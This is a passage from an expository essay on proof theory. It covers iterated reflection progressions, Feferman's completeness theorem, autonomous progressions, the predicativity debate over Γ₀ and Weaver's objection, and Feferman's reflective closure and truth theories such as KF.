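For the upper bound, they replaced the Kleene–Brouwer ordering with one that Christopher Ash and Julia Knight constructed in 1990. A program takes a Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence and computes an ordering, which has type ωⁿ if the sentence is true. If the sentence is false, the ordering begins with ωⁿ and continues with further copies of ωⁿ arranged like the rational numbers, so it contains infinite descents. Adding the extra element on top of the ordering gives every true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence a proof along some computable ordering of type ωⁿ + 1.

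This bound is sharp. For each n ≥ 1, some true Π₂ₙ sentence has no proof along any computable ordering of type ωⁿ or less. The argument resembles the one that limits local reflection to PA plus the true Π₁ sentences. A Σ₂ₙ sentence can express that the part of L below a given element fits inside a given ordinal below ωⁿ. Let T be the theory obtained by iterating uniform reflection ωⁿ times along the Cantor normal forms and adding all true Σ₂ₙ sentences. Then T contains every theory R(L) for which L has type at most ωⁿ. But the set of theorems of T has a Σ₂ₙ definition, and the set of true Π₂ₙ sentences does not, so T fails to prove at least one true Π₂ₙ sentence.

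The bound for O is different because each finite ordinal has only one notation in O, and the notations also show which elements are successors and which are limits. To meet these conditions, the proof replaces each point of the ordering with a copy of ω.

| True sentence | Computable ordering | Notation in O |
|---|---|---|
| Π₃ | ω + 1 | ω² + 1 |
| Π₅ | ω² + 1 | ω³ + 1 |
| Π₂ₙ₊₁ | ωⁿ + 1 | ωⁿ⁺¹ + 1 |

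For n = 0, the last column gives ω + 1, as in Turing's theorem. Pakhomov and colleagues suspect that the bounds for O are sharp at each level, but they prove this only for the overall bound, ω^ω. Every true sentence has a proof at some notation for an ordinal below ω^ω, and no smaller ordinal is enough for all of them. Jens Erik Fenstad claimed a similar improvement on Feferman's bound in 1968, but Steven Savitt found a mistake in his proof.

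### Why the theorem is a negative result

Pakhomov and colleagues call Feferman's completeness theorem "a negative result" because it shows that the number of reflection steps needed to prove a sentence does not measure the sentence's strength. Turing's theorem had already shown this for Π₁ sentences. For example, the consistency of ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, has a proof at ω + 1 if it is true, although ZF is much stronger than PA. Some true sentences with more quantifiers need longer progressions, so the length reflects a sentence's form more than its difficulty.

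These progressions get their power from the additional information in the choice of ordinal notations, not from their length, ω^ω. PA already proves transfinite induction up to ω^ω when the ordinals are written in Cantor normal form. Iterating uniform reflection along those notations up to ω^ω gives a single theory whose axioms a computer can list, and that theory is incomplete.

Stewart Shapiro remarked in 1998 that, by Feferman's theorem, anyone who could decide membership in O could determine the truth value of every arithmetical sentence. Franzén replied that this needs no theorem about reflection, because logicians already knew that deciding membership in O is harder than deciding arithmetical truth. He did not see how the completeness theorems could help philosophical discussion of what we can know in mathematics. He seems right about the theorems themselves, but his point doesn't settle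 what we can learn from progressions along orderings that we have independent reasons to trust.

### Paths through O

The completeness theorem lets the notation depend on the truth being proved. Someone extending a theory step by step would have to choose one notation at each limit ordinal and build on it. A path through O represents such a series of choices. It contains exactly one notation for every ordinal that has a notation, and each notation on it lies below all the later ones.

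Some paths are complete, meaning that the theories along them together prove every arithmetical truth. We could build one by going through the truths in turn and inserting a rigged notation for each on the way up, but this presupposes a list of the truths. Feferman and Clifford Spector showed in *Incompleteness along paths in progressions of theories* (1962) that every path with a Π¹₁ definition misses even some true Π₁ sentence, and that such paths exist. A Π¹₁ definition has the form "for every set X of numbers, …", where the rest is arithmetical. Since the set of arithmetical truths also has a Π¹₁ definition, a complete path is harder to specify than the truths themselves.

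Kreisel (1972), in *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions on Π¹₁-paths*, strengthened the result. Suppose that the theories along a Π¹₁ path settle every instance A(n) of some formula A. Then a computer can decide which instances are provable. Let A(n) be the statement that program n never halts. No computer can decide this for every n, so the path leaves some instance unsettled. That instance must be true, because if program n halted, PA would prove that it does, which would settle the instance.

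Franzén stressed that this incompleteness along a Π¹₁ path does not depend on how the theories describe their axioms, whereas the completeness theorems depend essentially on non-standard descriptions.

### Progressions along natural notations

In *Transfinite Progressions*, Franzén (2004) contrasts the work of Turing and Feferman with a second approach, which uses a single well-behaved ordering throughout. Turing had suggested something similar to partly rescue his ranking of theorems by depth. He recognized that all the theories in the progression would then be contained in a single theory, so the ranking couldn't cover every truth.

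Ulf Schmerl carried out this more limited programme from 1979, and Lev Beklemishev developed it further. They iterated principles weaker than full uniform reflection. Reflection for Πₙ sentences is only the claim that all Πₙ theorems of a theory are true, and for n = 1 it is equivalent to consistency. Schmerl showed that, over a suitable weak theory of arithmetic, α steps of reflection for Πₙ₊₁ sentences prove the same Πₙ sentences as ω^α steps of reflection for Πₙ sentences, for α ≥ 1.

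This gives another way to arrive at ε₀. One step of reflection for Π₂ sentences proves the same Π₁ theorems as ω steps of consistency, and one step for Π₃ sentences proves the same ones as ω^ω steps. PA is equivalent to the weak theory with reflection at every level. Proving all of PA's Π₁ theorems by iterating consistency therefore requires going through all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), …, whose limit is ε₀.

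The new measure is also finer than Gentzen's, which depends only on which orderings a theory can prove to be well-founded. Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024) point out in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* that even PA + Con(ZF) has the same ordinal as PA by Gentzen's measure. Walsh notes that PA + Con(PA) has the value ε₀·2 when we count steps of consistency.

The lengths of Turing progressions along a natural notation system follow regular laws. In *The logic of Turing progressions*, Hermo Reyes and Joosten (2018) constructed a formal calculus that includes Schmerl's formulas among its axioms and derives exactly the true relations between such progressions below ε₀. No similar laws could hold for lengths in O.

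### Why natural theories line up

These results bear on a wider puzzle about consistency strength, which logicians use to compare theories. A theory U is at least as strong as T if some weak theory proves that the consistency of U implies that of T. In general, two theories need not be comparable, but those that mathematicians have proposed for their own sake, from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, seem to be well-ordered by strength, apart from ties. Some are comparable even though they contradict each other. Sy Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann report that this pattern has been called "one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics".

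Walsh proposes that natural theories are linearly ordered by strength because they are equivalent, in proof-theoretic strength, to iterations of reflection along natural notations. Part of his evidence is that adding a consistency statement seems to be the smallest natural way to strengthen a theory. He and Antonio Montalbán considered computable functions g that map sentences to sentences such that if φ implies ψ, then g(φ) implies g(ψ). They proved that no such g always gives a sentence strictly stronger than φ and strictly weaker than φ together with the statement that φ is consistent.

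There are individual theories in between. Friedman, Rathjen and Weiermann found one by adding to PA a "slow" consistency statement, which asserts the consistency of larger and larger fragments of PA only as far as a very fast-growing function is defined. But the slow and ordinary versions coincide for any φ that implies the function is defined everywhere, so slow consistency is not a counterexample to the theorem.

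Further evidence comes from stronger theories, whose sentences can refer to sets of numbers. Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh ranked these theories by which ones prove that others are sound for Π¹₁ sentences. For a large class of sound theories, rigged as well as natural, a theory's rank equals its proof-theoretic ordinal. But this result doesn't settle the original puzzle, because the ranking by soundness can differ from the ranking by consistency.

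*A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength Ordering* (Pakhomov and Lazar, 2026) deals with consistency strength directly, but for a much smaller family of theories. Pakhomov and Lazar start from ACA₀ and apply several kinds of reflection and related operations in any finite combination. The resulting theories include several that logicians had studied for other reasons, and together they amount to the theory of bar induction, which allows transfinite induction along every well-ordering. Pakhomov and Lazar proved that the family is well-ordered by consistency strength, apart from ties. They say that whether it contains every natural theory in that range depends on an informal and partly subjective idea of naturalness.

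### The missing definition of "natural"

Kreisel gave an example of what a definition of "natural" would have to exclude. For any true Π₁ sentence, we can order the numbers in the usual way up to its first counterexample and backwards after that. Since there is no counterexample, this is the usual ordering of type ω. But transfinite induction along it, as the program describes it, proves the sentence, because a counterexample would create an infinite descending sequence. So if we defined the ordinal of a theory as the length of the shortest ordering along which induction proves its consistency, every theory would have an ordinal of at most ω.

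Requiring the ordering to be easy to compute does not help. Beklemishev and Pakhomov show that a version of Kreisel's ordering takes little more time to compute than it takes to read the two numbers being compared, because the program can delay its search for a counterexample until the numbers are very large. They also consider orderings that finite automata can recognize, since these machines are too weak to run an arbitrary search, but conclude that this approach does not solve the problem either.

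Beklemishev has also suggested taking the notations from the reflection principles themselves. The notations for PA are then expressions for repeated consistency statements of various strengths, ordered by what they imply. Walsh thinks the known results lend some support to treating reflection principles as canonical but are too coarse to single out this notation system. For now, logicians recognize natural notations case by case, so, as Beklemishev and Pakhomov concede, "calculating the proof-theoretic ordinal" of a theory has no fully definite meaning.

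## Iterating only along orderings already proved well-founded

The completeness theorems of Turing and Feferman allow any genuine notation as an index, even if nobody can tell that it is genuine. Kreisel suggested in 1958 that a progression should include a stage only if an earlier stage proves that the ordering leading to it is well-founded. Logicians call this requirement the autonomy condition, and they call progressions that satisfy it autonomous. Feferman had begun to work with this idea by 1961, according to *In memoriam Solomon Feferman 1928–2016*.

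For a progression that starts from PA, we first need a way to express well-foundedness in arithmetic. PA cannot quantify over sets of numbers, so we add a predicate letter X to the language and assume nothing about it, except that it may occur in the induction scheme. Let I(a) express transfinite induction for X on everything below a. A proof of I(a) uses no information about X, so it still works if we replace X with any arithmetical formula. The autonomous progression then has two rules:

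- PA is available from the start.
- If T_b is available and proves I(a), then T_a is available.

### Why the rigged notations drop out

In Turing's construction, the program e outputs suc(lim(e)) if it finds a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. PA proves that lim(e) would then lie below itself. Suppose that an available stage proves induction up to suc(lim(e)). We can apply this induction to the property of being different from lim(e). If there were a counterexample, an element would have this property whenever everything below it did, so lim(e) would be different from itself, which is absurd. The stage therefore already proves Fermat's last theorem, and we gain nothing by moving on to the rigged notation.

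The same happens with Feferman's theorem. In the short proof by Pakhomov and colleagues, PA plus induction along the ordering L proves the sentence φ. So any stage that proves the induction needed to iterate along L already proves φ.

This makes an autonomous progression a candidate model of earned trust, though the reasoner has earned only part of that trust. If an available stage is sound under every interpretation of X, then the orderings it proves well-founded are well-founded, and the stages along them are sound too. But T_b may prove I(a) without proving that T_a is sound, and if T_a contains T_b, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that T_b cannot prove it. Deriving the soundness of T_a from I(a) would require applying induction to the property "T_c is sound", which no arithmetical formula expresses, by Tarski's theorem. The reasoner must prove that the ordering is well-founded,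 but she takes a new step each time she goes from that proof to trusting T_a.

### Where the progression from PA stops

PA proves I(a) for every ordinal below ε₀ in Cantor normal form, so all the stages below ε₀ are available immediately. How much further the progression can go depends on how much induction each of these stages proves. With uniform reflection as the added principle, T_α has the proof-theoretic ordinal ε_α, where ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … are the successive solutions of ω^β = β. As in the step from PA to PA + RFN(PA), uniform reflection combines T_α's separate proofs of induction below ε_α into a single proof of induction up to ε_α. Gentzen's method turns a proof of induction up to β into one of induction up to ω^β, so by repeating it from ε_α + 1, T_(α+1) proves induction up to every ordinal below ε_(α+1).

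For theories that also have variables for sets, *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) outlines a proof, essentially due to Kreisel and Lévy, that uniform reflection for a suitable base theory plus full induction is equivalent, over the base, to transfinite induction up to ε₀. One step of reflection therefore gives no more than this induction. To derive reflection from induction, one turns each proof into an infinite tree that uses the ω-rule, removes the detours from the tree, and shows by induction up to ε₀ that every line is true. For longer progressions, *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) gives the ordinal ε_α for α rounds of Π¹₁ reflection over ACA₀. This form of reflection is the closest counterpart of uniform reflection over PA with the letter X.

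The stages below ε₀ therefore make available every stage below ε_(ε₀), which make available every stage below ε_(ε_(ε₀)), and so on. These ordinals approach the first α for which ε_α = α. Every stage below this limit has a proof-theoretic ordinal that is also below it, so no available stage proves that the limit is well-founded, and the progression stops.

This agrees with a result that Halbach states in another form and attributes to Feferman with two question marks. The autonomous progression of uniform reflection over PA proves the same arithmetical sentences as ω iterations of ACA, which is ACA₀ with induction for all formulas of its language. ACA has the ordinal ε_(ε₀), and each further iteration adds another ε to the subscript, so the limit is the first α with ε_α = α. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) proves that β rounds of the stronger Π¹₂ reflection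 over ACA₀ advance ω^β places along the sequence of ε's instead of β places. The first α with ε_α = α also satisfies ω^α = α, so an autonomous version of this stronger reflection would still stop at the same ordinal.

Feferman's completeness theorem shows that iterating reflection along notations for ordinals below ω^ω is enough to prove every arithmetical truth. The autonomous progression reaches much larger ordinals but proves far less. A computer can list all its theorems by searching for proofs of I(a) and adding each stage as it becomes available, so by Gödel's theorem the progression is incomplete.

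### Kreisel's analysis of finitism

Kreisel also used an autonomous progression to analyse finitism, the kind of reasoning with which David Hilbert hoped to justify the rest of mathematics. A finitist reasons about numbers and strings of symbols that one could in principle write down, and doesn't treat the numbers as a completed infinity. As Zach explains in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, Kreisel started from primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) and counted a statement as finitist if some stage of his progression proves it. On this account, the functions a finitist can justify are exactly those that PA proves to be defined everywhere, so the limit of finitism is ε₀, the ordinal of PA.

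William Tait argued in 1981 that finitism goes no further than PRA. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose lengths are fixed before they start. On Tait's view, a finitist can accept each definition of such a function but not the general principle that all of them are legitimate. Accepting that principle would require either the general notion of a function, which is not a finitist object, or a procedure that evaluates every primitive recursive function. No such procedure is primitive recursive. If it were, and f₀, f₁, f₂, … listed the primitive recursive functions of one variable, then f_n(n) + 1 would also be a primitive recursive function of n, but it differs from every function on the list.

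*From foundations to applications* (2026) describes a practical consequence involving WKL₀, a theory of infinite sets that proves a good deal of analysis. Wilfried Sieg constructed a primitive recursive function that converts any WKL₀ proof of a Π₁ sentence into a PRA proof of the same sentence. Tait's finitist can check each converted proof and accept its conclusion. But to trust WKL₀ in advance, he would need the reflection principle for its Π₁ theorems, and PRA does not prove that principle.

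In *Predicativity*, Feferman attributes the "unexpected strength" of Kreisel's finitist to an implicit notion of finitist well-ordering. He and Thomas Strahm worked out what follows from accepting finitist arithmetic without such a notion, and got a theory as strong as PRA. Feferman's diagnosis seems right. The autonomy condition determines how far a reasoner can go if she already treats a proof of well-foundedness as permission to continue, but it doesn't establish whether a finitist would treat it that way.

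### Predicativity and Γ₀

Predicativity requires that the definition of a set not refer to a totality that contains the set. The version logicians have studied most takes the natural numbers as given and builds sets of numbers in stages, using definitions that refer only to numbers and to sets from earlier stages.

Ramified analysis is a formal version of these stages. Arithmetical formulas define the sets of level 1, formulas that also quantify over sets of level 1 define those of level 2, and so on. RA_α is the theory of the levels up to α. In the 1950s, Hao Wang proposed allowing a level α if some earlier level contains a definition of a well-ordering of type α. This admits the order type of every computable well-ordering. But whether an ordering is a well-ordering depends on all sets of numbers, the kind of totality that a predicativist rejects. Kreisel's autonomy condition instead requires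 a proof that the ordering is a well-ordering. The proof need only concern sets of the lowest level, because we can rewrite it for sets of any level that becomes available later.

To describe where the autonomous progression from PA stops, we need functions that grow faster than α ↦ ε_α. Oswald Veblen defined a series of them, starting with V(0, β) = ω^β and V(1, β) = ε_β. V(2, β) runs through the solutions of ε_α = α, and each later function runs through the common solutions of the corresponding equations for all earlier functions. The autonomous progression from PA stops at V(2, 0). Γ₀ is the first ordinal α for which V(α, 0) = α. It is the limit of the sequence with γ₀ = 1 and γ_(n+1) = V(γ_n, 0), so γ₁ = V(1, 0) = ε₀.

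Feferman in 1964 and Kurt Schütte in 1965 showed independently that the autonomous progression of ramified theories stops at Γ₀. Feferman also obtained Γ₀ from an autonomous progression of uniform reflection that starts from a suitable theory S₀ of numbers and sets. This progression goes further than the one from PA because its stages prove that new sets exist, and induction involving these sets yields larger well-orderings.

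A single theory, such as ATR₀, can also have the strength of the whole progression. ATR₀ lets one construct sets by arithmetical steps along any well-ordering. Feferman calls such theories "locally" justifiable, meaning that each theorem can be justified predicatively, at least indirectly, though the theory as a whole may not be.

### Weaver's objection

Nik Weaver challenged this account in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, posted in 2005. He argues that if we can show that a reasoner would accept every statement in some collection, she should be able to see this too. She could then assert that the whole collection is consistent, and so go beyond it. Weaver allows for exceptions, such as a finitist who doesn't recognize infinite collections, but thinks that defenders of Γ₀ have never shown that the predicativist is such an exception.

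In Feferman's progression of theories S_a, the predicativist follows a rule: once she has proved I(a), she may accept any theorem of S_a. Weaver asks why she shouldn't also accept the general principle "for every a, if I(a), then all theorems of S_a hold", with one axiom for each formula. This principle would take her past the limit:

1. I(γ₀) holds, since γ₀ is 1.
2. For every n, a uniform construction gives a proof of I(γ_(n+1)) in the stage at γ_n or slightly above it.
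3. So if I(γ_n) holds, the general principle gives I(γ_(n+1)).
4. By ordinary induction, I(γ_n) holds for every n. Since Γ₀ is the limit of the γ_n, I(Γ₀) holds as well.

Weaver also doubts that the predicativist is entitled to the rule. I(a) gives her induction for sets, but to conclude that S_a is sound she would need induction for the property "S_b is sound", which does not define a set predicatively. The defenders therefore face a dilemma. If the predicativist doesn't understand why well-foundedness makes S_a trustworthy, she should stop well below Γ₀. If she does, she should accept the general principle and go beyond Γ₀. Weaver credits William Howard with the second point.

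### The replies

Kreisel originally answered that the general principle involves the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver replies that each individual use of the rule involves the same concept. Kreisel later gave another answer, which Weaver reconstructs with some hesitation. On this reading, the proof for γ_(n+2) needs sets that exist only after the proof for γ_(n+1), so nobody can survey the whole series in advance. But by that standard the predicativist couldn't even reach level ω of the ramified hierarchy, since she would have to see that levels 1, 2, 3, … all exist without constructing them one at a time.

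Tait and Harvey Friedman replied to Weaver on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Tait (2006) says in *Nik Weaver's conceptualism and the correctness of the Schütte-Feferman analysis* that every deduction in a system can be valid on some conception of mathematics even though the statement that they are all valid is not. His example is his own account of finitism. Friedman (2006), in *Weaver's error?*, distinguishes between acting under a rule and accepting that the rule is valid. Feferman claims only that predicativists act under the rule, and he says so as an outside observer. Friedman adds that Γ₀ is an interesting stopping place whether or not it captures a philosophical position, and he doubts that anyone has given a convincing analysis of predicativity.

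Their distinction is sound, and PA illustrates it. Whenever PA proves □A, it also proves A, because its Σ₁ theorems are true. Yet by Löb's theorem, it proves the implication □A → A only when A is a theorem. In *Feferman-Schutte*, his answer to Tait, Weaver conceded the possibility but pointed out that the usual argument for Γ₀ starts with a system that the predicativist trusts as a whole, and adds reflection principles because of that trust. In *what is predicativity?* he complained that nobody had explained how we can see that every axiom has a predicative justification when the predicativist can't.

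The best available explanation is that the rule starts from a proof of I(a), whereas the general principle only assumes that I(a) is true. A proof can contain more information, since we can rewrite it for sets of higher levels. Koskensilta, a participant, sketched how one might turn the proofs in S_a into infinite trees and use the proof of I(a) to simplify them until their conclusions are evidently true. Weaver replied in *Feferman-Schutte* that Kreisel had suggested much the same in 1970 without giving the details. He also argues in his paper that if there were a uniform method of this kind, the predicativist could formalize it in a theory, apply reflection once to that theory, and obtain the general principle.

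Weaver has the better argument about what a reasoner ought to accept. Tait's finitist has a specific reason to stop, because he lacks the general notion of a function. The predicativist accepts induction over all numbers and follows the same recipe at every step, and nobody has identified what she fails to understand that would make her stop. Tait conceded part of the case. He thought one should know that no sequence whatever descends forever from β before introducing sets of a new level β, but the available theories prove this only for sequences of limited levels. He knew of no answer to this from Feferman or Schütte.

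But Weaver's argument doesn't affect the theorem that the rule, followed step by step, leads exactly to Γ₀. The argument also applies outside predicativity. Someone who extends PA autonomously and understands the procedure can add uniform reflection for all the available stages together, and so pass the first α with ε_α = α. To stay below the limit, a reasoner must follow the rule without ever trusting it as a whole. The artificial agents discussed later are similar, in that they never learn the limit of what they accept.

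Weaver argues that predicative methods reach the small Veblen ordinal, which is well above Γ₀, and probably much larger ordinals. His view has found little support. Avron (2024), in *Poincaré–Weyl's Predicativity*, agrees that Γ₀ is not the limit and says that logicians have "almost totally ignored" Weaver's criticism. One of Avron's examples is ATR, which adds the full induction scheme to ATR₀. Everyone accepts that scheme as predicative, yet the ordinal of ATR is far larger than Γ₀. The example is weaker than it looks, because those who defend Γ₀ as the limit claim only that each theorem of ATR₀ has a predicative justification, and accepting each theorem individually doesn't commit them to the whole theory.

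Feferman wrote a detailed critique of Weaver's paper in 2005. By then he had his own reservations about autonomous progressions, because he thought an account of what follows from accepting some basic concepts should not use ordinals unless those concepts already involve them. His reflective closure of 1991 uses a truth predicate instead, and in its strongest form it also reaches Γ₀.

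## Feferman's reflective closure

In *Reflecting on incompleteness* (1991), Feferman asked what someone ought to accept if she has accepted a given theory. He wanted "a more realistic and perspicuous finite generation procedure" than a transfinite progression, and had presented the idea in a 1979 lecture at a meeting on Gödel's work. He relied on truth rather than well-orderings because, as Strahm notes in *Unfolding schematic systems* (2016), the notion of a well-ordering is not obviously part of our conception of the natural numbers. Someone who reflects on a theory she accepts will consider whether its theorems are true, and then reason about sentences that themselves mention truth.

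### What a truth predicate adds

The simplest case is a truth predicate for PA. We add a symbol T to the language, write T(A) for "A is true", and adopt these axioms for all arithmetical sentences:

- An equation is true if and only if its two sides have the same value.
- ¬A is true if and only if A is not true.
- A ∧ B is true if and only if A and B are both true.
- "For every x, φ(x)" is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every number n.

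Logicians call these axioms compositional, because they relate the truth of a sentence to the truth of its parts. The resulting theory, CT(PA), also has an induction axiom for every formula that contains T. It proves global reflection for PA, by the following argument:

1. PA has finitely many axioms besides induction. CT(PA) proves that each of them is true.
2. Let φ(x) be any arithmetical formula. Suppose that φ(0) is true and that φ(n + 1) is true whenever φ(n) is. The new language can express the property "φ(n) is true", so induction for this property shows that φ(n) is true for every n. By the last axiom, "for every x, φ(x)" is true. This single argument covers all the induction axioms of PA.
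3. The axioms of logic are true, and the rules of logic lead from truths to truths. For instance, A → B amounts to ¬(A ∧ ¬B), so if A and A → B are true, B is true too.
4. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of PA is true.

The consistency of PA follows, since 0 = 1 is not true. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because T applies only to sentences that don't contain T, so CT(PA) proves the soundness of PA but not its own soundness.

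Steps 2 and 4 both use induction for formulas that contain T. Without this induction, the truth axioms would add no arithmetical theorems. With it, CT(PA) proves the same arithmetical sentences as ACA, whose ordinal is ε_(ε₀), so adding one truth predicate yields the same arithmetical theorems as ε₀ rounds of uniform reflection. *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* (2026) describes an intermediate case. If induction for formulas containing T is restricted to those with bounded quantifiers, the truth predicate yields the same arithmetical theorems as ω rounds, and a similar truth theory over the set theory ZFC proves ω rounds of reflection for ZFC.

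The proof also depends on how the axioms are organized. Halbach points out that it works for theories whose axioms come from finitely many schemes, but that a theory can have infinitely many axioms without the common pattern that step 2 relies on.

### A predicate that applies to itself

We could repeat the construction by adding a second truth predicate for sentences that contain T, then a third, and so on. These levels of truth correspond to the levels of ramified analysis, because "x belongs to the set that φ defines" can be read as "φ(x) is true". But indexing the levels requires ordinals, which Feferman wanted to avoid, so he used a single truth predicate that also applies to sentences containing it.

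The compositional axioms do not extend to all such sentences. Let λ be the sentence ¬T(l), where l is a term for the code number of λ. If we also require T(A) to be true exactly when A is, this "liar sentence" leads to the same contradiction as in Tarski's theorem.

Saul Kripke showed in 1975 how to avoid the contradiction by leaving some sentences without a truth value. His construction starts with no true sentences about truth and adds them in stages. T(A) becomes true after A has become true, and ¬T(A) becomes true after ¬A has. Eventually the process reaches a fixed point, where further stages add nothing. In the smallest fixed point, neither λ nor ¬λ is true.

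Feferman turned this construction into axioms, now known as the Kripke–Feferman theory, or KF. They treat truth and falsity separately, where "A is false" means that ¬A is true:

| Sentence | True if and only if | False if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| an equation | its sides have the same value | its sides have different values |
| ¬A | A is false | A is true |
| A ∧ B | A and B are both true | A or B is false |
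| for every x, φ(x) | φ(n) is true for every n | φ(n) is false for some n |
| T(A) | A is true | A is false |

The axioms of KF allow a sentence to be neither true nor false, or to be both. But KF proves that every arithmetical sentence is either true or false and not both, so it contains CT(PA).

KF is the ordinary reflective closure of PA, and it is as strong as ramified analysis with all levels below ε₀. The bound again comes from Gentzen, whose argument also applies to formulas that contain T, so KF proves transfinite induction for them up to any ordinal below ε₀. With induction up to α, KF can show that a sentence is either true or false, and not both, if its truth ascriptions are nested fewer than α levels deep. T satisfies the compositional axioms on these sentences. KF thus recovers the levels of truth below ε₀, although its axioms don't mention levels. Its proof-theoretic ordinal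 is V(ε₀, 0), which is larger than V(2, 0), where the autonomous progression from PA stops.

### The substitution rule

KF proves induction up to every ordinal below V(ε₀, 0) for arithmetical formulas, but only below ε₀ for formulas that contain T. Feferman's schematic reflective closure removes this mismatch.

The reflective closure starts from a version of PA with a single induction axiom, stated for a predicate letter P instead of separately for each formula. On Feferman's view, someone who accepts this axiom takes it to apply to "any language which one comes to recognize as embodying meaningful basic notions" (quoted in Strahm), rather than to a fixed list of formulas. The substitution rule expresses this attitude. If a theorem A(P) does not contain T, we may replace P in it with any formula, including one that contains T.

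The rule leads upwards as follows, where I(α) again expresses transfinite induction for P up to α:

1. Suppose that the theory proves I(α).
2. By substitution, it proves induction up to α for every formula that contains T.
3. T therefore behaves like α levels of compositional truth.
4. With these levels, the theory proves I(V(α, 0)).
5. I(V(α, 0)) doesn't contain T, so the rule applies to it in turn.

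Starting from α = 1, this gives ε₀, then V(ε₀, 0), and so on, in a sequence whose limit is Γ₀. The schematic reflective closure of PA is as strong as ramified analysis with all levels below Γ₀, Feferman's limit of predicativity. Ordinals appear in the proof of this result but not in the theory.

The rule must be restricted to theorems without T. KF with the letter P proves that P(0) is true if and only if P(0). The first half refers to P(0) by its code number, which substitution does not change. Without the restriction, replacing P(x) with x = x would give "P(0) is true", and replacing it with x ≠ x would give "P(0) is not true".

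Substitution also has to be a rule, not an implication, because I(α) might hold only for a particular choice of P. If P(x) is x = x, for example, induction for P holds along every ordering, well-founded or not. We can replace P only when we have proved I(α) without assuming anything about P. So Feferman has a better reason for stopping at a rule here than he had with progressions. Weaver's general principle would require assuming that induction holds for every set of numbers, and the language has no quantifier over sets. But his wider objection, that someone who trusts the whole procedure can go beyond it, applies to the schematic closure too.

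### Unfolding

Feferman came to think that the truth theory, as an explanation of what is implicit in a theory, "still has an air of artificiality". Strahm mentions two reasons: the truth axioms may be less evident than the axioms of the starting theory, and coding sentences as numbers already requires some arithmetic. In 1996 Feferman proposed a different procedure called unfolding. Feferman and Strahm's *Unfolding finitist arithmetic* (2010) frames the question as which operations and predicates, and which principles about them, one ought to accept if one has accepted a schematic theory.

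Their main example starts with very little. It has zero, the successor and predecessor operations, and three axioms: zero is not a successor, the predecessor of x + 1 is x, and induction holds for P. There is no addition or multiplication. Unfolding adds these resources together with the substitution rule:

| Unfolding | What it adds | Strength | One substitution leads from α to |
|---|---|---|---|
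| Operational | rules of computation, which can apply to one another | PA | – |
| Predicate, without join | predicates built with "not", "and" and "every" | ramified analysis below ω | ε_α |
| Full | join, which combines a sequence of predicates into one | ramified analysis below Γ₀ | V(α, 0) |

In the operational unfolding, we can define addition as a rule of computation, but we still have to prove that the rule always produces a number. We do this by substituting "y + x is a number" for P in the induction axiom. The second unfolding has the ordinal V(2, 0), so it gets exactly as far as the autonomous progression of uniform reflection from PA. Join lets us continue past limit stages by collecting all the earlier levels into a single predicate.

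The full unfolding and the schematic reflective closure both lead to Γ₀, which is good evidence that Γ₀ is not an artifact of the Kripke–Feferman axioms. It is weaker evidence that Γ₀ is the limit of what arithmetic implicitly contains, because both constructions rely on the same substitution rule.

Unfolding also helps explain the disagreement between Tait and Kreisel about the limits of finitism. All three unfoldings of finitist arithmetic are as strong as PRA, which is Tait's limit. If the starting theory also contains a form of the bar rule, which allows induction along an ordering once it is proved well-founded, all three are as strong as PA, which is Kreisel's limit. So which limit is right depends on whether a finitist accepts such a rule.

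### Classical reasoning about non-classical truth

KF uses classical logic, so λ ∨ ¬λ is a theorem. But in the smallest fixed point, neither λ nor ¬λ is true, so their disjunction isn't true either. Someone who accepts KF therefore accepts sentences that are not true in KF's sense of "true".

Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai (2021), in *Hypatia's silence*, argue that this makes KF unsuitable for justifying new mathematics. They prove that KF conflicts even with the claim that all theorems of classical logic are true. A slightly simplified version of their argument runs:

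1. λ ∨ ¬λ is a theorem of logic. If it is true, then λ is true or λ is false.
2. If λ is true, then ¬T(λ) is true, so T(λ) is false, and hence λ is false.
3. If λ is false, then ¬T(λ) is false, so T(λ) is true, and hence λ is true.
4. In either case, λ is both true and false.

KF allows a sentence to be both true and false, so this is not yet a contradiction. It becomes one if we add an axiom that no sentence is both, as many users of KF do.

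The best-known classical alternative, Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's theory FS, has a different problem, which is that adding global reflection makes it inconsistent. For a certain sentence γ, FS proves that γ is true, that "γ is true" is true, and so on for every finite number of repetitions. It also proves that the claim fails for some number of repetitions. Global reflection combines the separate proofs into one proof that the claim holds for every number, which contradicts this.

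The damage to KF is limited, because its arithmetical theorems are all true and it proves that no arithmetical sentence is both true and false. A referee of *Hypatia's silence* suggested that this might be enough for the foundations of mathematics. Fischer and colleagues reply that some of KF's arithmetical theorems can be proved only by using sentences about truth, so we need a separate argument that using them is safe. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't affect Feferman's calculation of how strong the closure is. The trouble is with his question about what someone who accepts PA *ought* to accept, since it would be odd if accepting PA obliged her to accept a theory of truth that she could not consistently call true.

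William Reinhardt suggested in 1986 that we accept only the sentences that KF proves to be true, and treat the rest of KF as an instrument. *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* (2020) compares this with Hilbert's plan to justify infinitary mathematics by finitary means. The sentences that KF proves to be true are true in all of Kripke's fixed points, but they obey a logic weaker than classical logic.

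Halbach and Leon Horsten axiomatized truth directly in such a logic in 2006. Their theory, PKF, has natural truth principles but is much weaker than KF. For formulas containing T, PKF proves transfinite induction only below ω^ω, while KF proves it below ε₀. The ordinal of PKF is V(ω, 0), compared with V(ε₀, 0) for KF. Gentzen's argument for induction below ε₀ uses properties of the form "if φ holds below β, then φ holds below β + ω^α", and PKF has no conditional that works properly here when φ contains T. *Nonclassical truth with classical strength* (2020) adds a suitable conditional and recovers the strength of KF. With Feferman's substitution rule, it also recovers the strength of the schematic closure.

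### Reflection over weaker truth principles

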